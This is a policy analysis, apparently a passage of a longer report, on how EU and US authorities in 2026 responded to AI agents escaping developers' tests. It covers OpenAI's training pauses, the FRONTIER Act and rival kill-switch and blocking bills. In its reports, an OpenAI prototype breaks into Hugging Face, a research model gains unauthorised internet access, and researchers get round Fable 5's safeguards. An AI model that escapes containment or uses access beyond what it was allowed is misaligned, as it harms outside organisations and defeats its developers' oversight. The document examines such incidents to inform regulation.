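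Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. OpenAI said publicly that neither it nor the wider AI community had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a framework with several governments' agencies. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has limits and that lawmakers should expand existing laws to cover such incidents at any company. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) still found in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decided how, when and what to report.

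Lawmakers could close much of the gap by requiring developers to report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without permission, even if the model is not on the market and no one is harmed. This rule would produce some trivial reports, such as one about an agent guessing the password of an abandoned test account, and the AI Office's 38-person safety team would have to review them. But companies could tell much more easily whether they had to report, and they would have far less excuse for failing to do so.

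### From information requests to possible formal cases

In August, the AI Office had asked many developers about their general practices. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their own incidents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen did not name the companies when she spoke in Dublin on 14 October about the Office's work. Five days earlier, she had told the Scientific Panel that the Office's questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

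On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. It had confirmed neither the investigations nor a date. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

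The Commission's reported questions give some idea of the case it might bring. It asked for more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. It would need that information to argue, as the anonymous official did, that an escape matters legally once it reaches the EU market. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory is broader because it covers what the companies did before anything escaped.

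The Commission would be safer in court with the narrower case, arguing that developers of models already on sale had not adequately assessed the risk of an escape during testing. If it instead relied on OpenAI's prototype and won, every developer of highly capable models would have to treat its laboratory as regulated. The judges might, however, rule against it and exempt internal models in terms that would bind the Office for years. The Office may accept that risk because winning the broader case would be much more valuable to it, but it could also ask lawmakers to amend the Act.

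Other laws apply whether or not a model is on the market. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating several AI companies over risks to consumers, and on 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. Bot Mutiny also reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

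These routes also have problems. Liability under hacking laws usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and no one at OpenAI is known to have told the models to attack Hugging Face. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out to Soares that under the EU's product liability law, a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether that should be enough, or whether authorities should examine what the developer did to prevent it. The second approach makes more sense when a developer was testing a model because it might be good at hacking, since the developer knew what kind of danger to guard against.

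### OpenAI pauses its own training

OpenAI stopped some of its work much sooner than a regulator could have. After the Hugging Face incident, it isolated the prototype's weights and delayed reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models. On 18 August, six days before the AI Office sent its first formal requests, it announced a two-week pause in some of this training, as Axios reported. Because a research model had gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped some work again from 20 September to 1 October, including training and evaluation of its most capable models.

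In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

The AI Office would have struggled to order either pause. By mid-August it had the powers in Article 93, but restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market, so they would have had no effect on a model that had not been released. The Office can also request safeguards against a systemic risk, and a pause in training might count as a safeguard. But it would first have to consult the AI Board, evaluate the model and establish a serious concern, which would probably take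 longer than the pause did. It would also have to show that the Act applied to a model still in training.

An interim measure would be faster, but it requires an apparent infringement. On 20 September, the Office would have had to argue that limited internet access during a test broke a law whose application to tests was in dispute. OpenAI could have challenged the order in court and might well have won.

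| Authority | What it could do about an unreleased model in September 2026 | Could it clearly stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Request information and, if the Act applies, evaluate the model and request safeguards | No |
| California | Receive summaries of risks from internal use, and sue over broken promises | No |
| China's internet regulator | Refuse to accept a filing when the company wants to launch a public service | No |
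| US Federal Trade Commission | Demand documents and negotiate or seek an order over unfair or deceptive practices | Not without a case |

The US federal government had no law designed for this purpose either. Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, members of Congress proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026).

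OpenAI could act quickly because it did not have to prove its case to anyone. Its engineers could see the problem, and its managers could stop the training before they understood the cause. An authority would rarely have the same information in time, so a company's willingness to stop training is a better safeguard here than a regulator's power to force it to.

But OpenAI also chose what to pause, for how long and when it was safe to start again. The September escape came only weeks after the August pause, so the first round of changes had not been enough. Competitors did not have to stop, and a company that pauses alone risks falling behind, which gives it a reason to resume early. The AI Office could limit OpenAI's control over these decisions without winning the argument over unreleased models. If it opened a case about GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could offer to keep its training offline and maintain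 the 35-second stop, and the Commission could make that promise binding. OpenAI would then need the Commission's agreement to drop either safeguard, no matter how much training without internet access held it back.

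## Washington debates a power to block models, 2026

No federal law lets an American official stop the release of an AI model simply because it is unsafe. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers to submit models for testing and signed a safety accord with them. Members of Congress proposed several ways to turn such requests into orders, but none of their bills had become law by early December.

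### Testing by consent

The Commerce Department tests models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share their models with the department's testers, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to reviews before release, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). CAISI can warn a developer about a danger it finds, but it cannot make the developer delay the release.

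On 2 June President Trump added a second arrangement with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Newsday reported that he had postponed a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead. In the meantime, the review period shrank from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

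Wilson Sonsini explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a classified test to identify "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, they had to design a voluntary programme in which developers of those models let the government examine them before release. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered.

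Developers can decline to take part without breaking any law. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary only "in form", because it sets up a government-managed review period before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. The programme could therefore delay some releases even though nobody can order a delay.

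The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so smaller developers do not know which models it covers or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful ones. Keeping the hacking tests secret is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. Hiding the threshold for coverage is harder to justify, because outsiders then cannot check whether the NSA treats competitors alike.

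### The accord of 29 September

After AI agents had escaped from several companies' tests, Trump invited technology executives to lunch at the White House. He and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it says companies should establish:

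1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to make sure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This commitment is broader than the EU's definition of a serious incident, because it covers a break-in that harms nobody.

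The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him calling it "almost like a constitution". A company that skips its outside audit would face bad publicity, but no regulator could fine it for breaking the accord.

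State law and consumer protection law might make some of these promises enforceable. If a developer includes them in the safety framework that California requires it to publish, the state can sue the developer for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission could also argue that a company deceived customers by advertising audits that never took place.

The accord leaves open whether lawmakers should eventually make its measures law. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and in early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the force includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. The force can coordinate federal agencies, but it cannot give them powers over companies beyond those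 Congress has granted.

### How export controls took a model offline

The Commerce Department's June order barring foreigners from Anthropic's new models had already shown that the government could remove a model indirectly. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The model would then find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. The department responded with export controls.

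Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

Export controls therefore worked like a post-release order, but largely by accident. A developer that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. Congress wrote these laws to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a model that endangers people at home. They also give a company little protection, because US law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

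### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would give the commerce secretary a dedicated power to suspend or restrict a company's development, internal use or release of a model. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's law. Because the power extends to development and internal use, it avoids the EU's dispute over models that have not reached the market.

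The secretary could act if a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk, under the bill, is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
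- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as theft or murder if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster itself may be years away. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word meaningless, and a court would have to decide.

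The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the order can come first. The company then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Federal contracting rules define the same phrase as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard.

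A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. To continue the restriction, the secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge decides whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful and does not reassess whether the model is dangerous.

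A company that disobeys an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might still profit from a popular model despite the fine. But the bill also requires a court to issue an injunction against a company that violates an order. Anyone who wilfully directs a violation could go to prison for up to ten years, a risk few executives would accept for a product launch. The European Commission has no comparable threat when it asks a developer to withdraw a model.

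The bill would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Developers would also have to report any loss of control over a model, even if it had harmed nobody. This requirement would probably cover OpenAI's escaped prototype, which fell outside California's reporting rules.

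*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, objects that the government would learn a lot but could act only on large events. If an escaped agent stole $200 million from small businesses, the developer would have to report the loss of control, but the secretary could issue an emergency order only if the model also threatened much greater harm.

### Four rival approaches

On the same day, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Under the bill, Roll Call reports, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. A company could pay up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million for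 ignoring a shutdown order.

The switch matters because an order to stop a model is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. OpenAI has already built one for its own training jobs. The kill-switch bill would require every covered company to have a way to stop its models in place before an emergency, while the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers rely on companies already being able to stop their models when told to.

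Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a bill giving the government access to models 45 days before release, with daily penalties for developers that did not comply. Opponents blocked the bill, which would have made the pre-release testing in Trump's order compulsory and given officials 50% more time to complete it.

A separate group of senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, has been negotiating a broader bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government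 should have and who should test the models.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, which could shift part of the burden of proof to the company. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to justify an order, so weak evidence favours release. If developers instead had to document that they met a duty of care, a company that had hardly tested its model would be in a worse position than one that had tested it thoroughly.

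Anthropic had been circulating its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, partly because it would not require the organisations that evaluate models to have a licence.

| Proposal | What triggers a block? | Who decides? | Who must prove what? | What if the company refuses? |
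|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk from development, internal use or release | The commerce secretary, with later court review | The secretary must show adequate evidence at a hearing | Up to $10 million a day, an injunction and possibly prison |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | An emergency such as loss of control | Homeland Security, under CISA's rules | Depends partly on how CISA defines an emergency | Up to $20 million a day |
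| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | An advanced model judged unsafe | The government, with a right to go to court | The developer may have to show reasonable precautions | Not settled by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court | The government must prove the risk | The company would be defying a court |

### A dangerous result before a launch

Suppose a developer gives CAISI a new model on 1 March 2027 and plans to launch it on 31 March. On 10 March the testers find that the model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and that they can get past its filters in an afternoon. The developer improves the filters, considers them good enough and refuses to postpone the launch.

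Under the law as of December 2026, CAISI could repeat its warning and other officials could apply pressure, but the developer could still launch on 31 March. The Commerce Department might try export controls again, but if the developer could by then check its users' nationality, Americans would still get the model on time.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could give the company a week to fix the problem and then issue a provisional order on 17 March. If the company requested a hearing on the last possible day, 27 March, the secretary would have to decide it by 26 April. The provisional order would lapse on 1 May, so the secretary would have to issue a final order before then. A final order issued on 28 April would keep the model off the market until 27 July, making the launch almost four months late, unless a court intervened or the secretary lifted the order earlier. The secretary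 would have to lift it early if the company made the model safe enough.

Lieu and Moran's bill might not help with a dangerous test result. The model has done what its testers asked, so nobody has lost control of it. Homeland Security could act only if CISA's rules also treated such a result as an emergency. The bill would fit the Hugging Face case much better, because the model in that case was already attacking another company.

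Schatz and Warner's bill would have required access by 14 February, 45 days before the launch. A developer that waited until 1 March to give access would have been about two weeks late and could have faced penalties. The earlier deadline would have given testers more time to show the company how they got past the filters. But access alone does not stop a company from releasing a model if it disagrees with the testers' findings.

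The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft would let the government block the launch, and the developer would have to go to court to reverse the decision. Anthropic's draft would instead give the government three weeks after the test to persuade a judge that the risk was both catastrophic and imminent. If the government needed longer, the developer could launch in the meantime. A ruling in May could still stop most of the danger from a hosted chatbot, but it would come too late if the developer had published the weights on 31 March.

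The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness once a model's weights are public. Its orders also apply to modified versions of the model, but they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who downloaded the weights on 31 March and retrained them would not be bound, so the secretary would have to act before publication.

### Constitutional objections

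The First Amendment makes it very difficult for the US government to stop speech in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A developer could argue that a model's weights and answers are speech too. In 1999 a federal appeals court accepted a related argument about encryption software, but it withdrew the ruling to rehear the case and never issued a new one.

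The government would reply that it is regulating what a model does. It would argue that people don't read a model's weights for a message, and that a program that breaks into a hospital's computers isn't expressing an opinion. In May 2025, in an early ruling in a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

This reply works better for some dangers than for others. An order against an agent that carries out cyberattacks restricts conduct, but an order against a model that explains how to make a virus restricts information, which is much closer to speech. The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by excluding information already available elsewhere in similar form. An order requiring a filter on virus-related answers would also be easier to defend than one blocking the whole model, even for people who use it to write letters.

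The second constitutional objection concerns fair procedure. The secretary could stop a company's main product without a prior hearing, and could choose the official who held the hearing afterwards. Courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the company might never get a ruling on whether the order had been lawful.

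American courts allow officials to act before holding a hearing in an emergency. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure of spoiled food without a hearing in 1908 and immediate orders to stop dangerous mining in 1981, because the owners could contest these actions afterwards. The FRONTIER Act offers a hearing within weeks, so its basic design would probably survive a court challenge. The bar on court review is harder to defend. The bill allows court challenges to the law's constitutionality, but a claim that a particular order violated a company's rights might have to wait. Lawmakers could fix this by letting a judge review a provisional order within, say, ten days.

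### Mistakes and favouritism

Even honest testers will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that 2% of new models really pose a catastrophic risk, and that a test catches 90% of those but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the safe ones. The chance that a model that fails the test is really dangerous is

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

If the government blocked every model that failed, nearly three-quarters of its orders would block safe products. Companies would lose sales, and hospitals and software firms would wait longer for tools that could help them find weaknesses in their own systems.

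This is a good argument against long bans based on one result, but also for a short provisional order. Testers could use the 45 days to run a second test. If that test were independent, had the same error rates and also found a danger, the chance that the model is dangerous would rise to about 87%. In practice the two tests would share some flaws, so the chance would rise by less. An order can also restrict only part of a model's use, which would reduce the harm done by a mistaken order.

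Critics can also point to the risk of political abuse. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, and the secretary would not need the agreement of the department's AI security chief. A federal judge had already found in August that the administration had punished Anthropic for its public criticism in its dispute with the Pentagon. An official could also show favouritism by blocking one company's model on thin evidence while ignoring similar evidence about another's. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

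The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against the first kind of abuse. The secretary would have to give reasons, publish final orders with any necessary redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. The bill would also bar the president and all federal agencies from using any other means to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration would have to follow the bill's procedure before using export controls for this purpose.

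But this last safeguard applies only when an imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial reason for the government's action. If the Commerce Department said that Fable 5 posed a smaller risk to national security, it could still use export controls, with fewer protections for the company. Officials would therefore have more freedom to act against a lesser danger than against a catastrophic one. The bill also does little about favouritism, because nobody could force the secretary to issue an order.

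### Whether federal law should replace state law

The dispute over pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, may be harder to settle than the one over blocking releases. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Many companies agree, because they would otherwise have to track different deadlines and definitions in every state that passes a law.

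Opponents come from both parties. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called pre-emption of state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Activists on the left and right wanted states to remain free to go further. States had acted while Congress had not, so a weak federal law that overrode theirs could leave the public with less protection than before.

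The June draft would have overridden a California law on disclosing training data, though Pillsbury describes the draft's pre-emption as temporary. The FRONTIER Act is narrower in subject but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the Act's targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

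In exchange for losing the right to write their own disclosure rules, states would gain power to enforce the federal ones. Their attorneys general could receive federal reports and sue developers under the federal act. They could seek up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued, while California's law allows up to $1 million per violation in total. The trade is reasonable if the federal rules stay strong. However, the bill lets officials raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so a future administration could exempt more companies, and states could not apply their own disclosure rules to those companies.

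The bill would leave a gap for smaller models from the start. It would stop states from requiring developers to report safety incidents involving any AI model, but its own reporting duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a smaller model escaped from a test, neither the states nor the federal government could require a report under a law written for AI developers.

The bill's text seems to leave states free to pass a much stricter law. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 combined a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases with audits and reporting duties. A state law with only the ban would fall outside all three areas. Companies would still argue that the ban conflicted with the federal system, and they might win. If Congress wants only the commerce secretary to decide which models are too dangerous to release, it should say so in the bill.

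The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would override some of them, though the company said the wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration has gone to court. Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

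Public opinion gives Congress a reason to act. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But as of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) listed no action after the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
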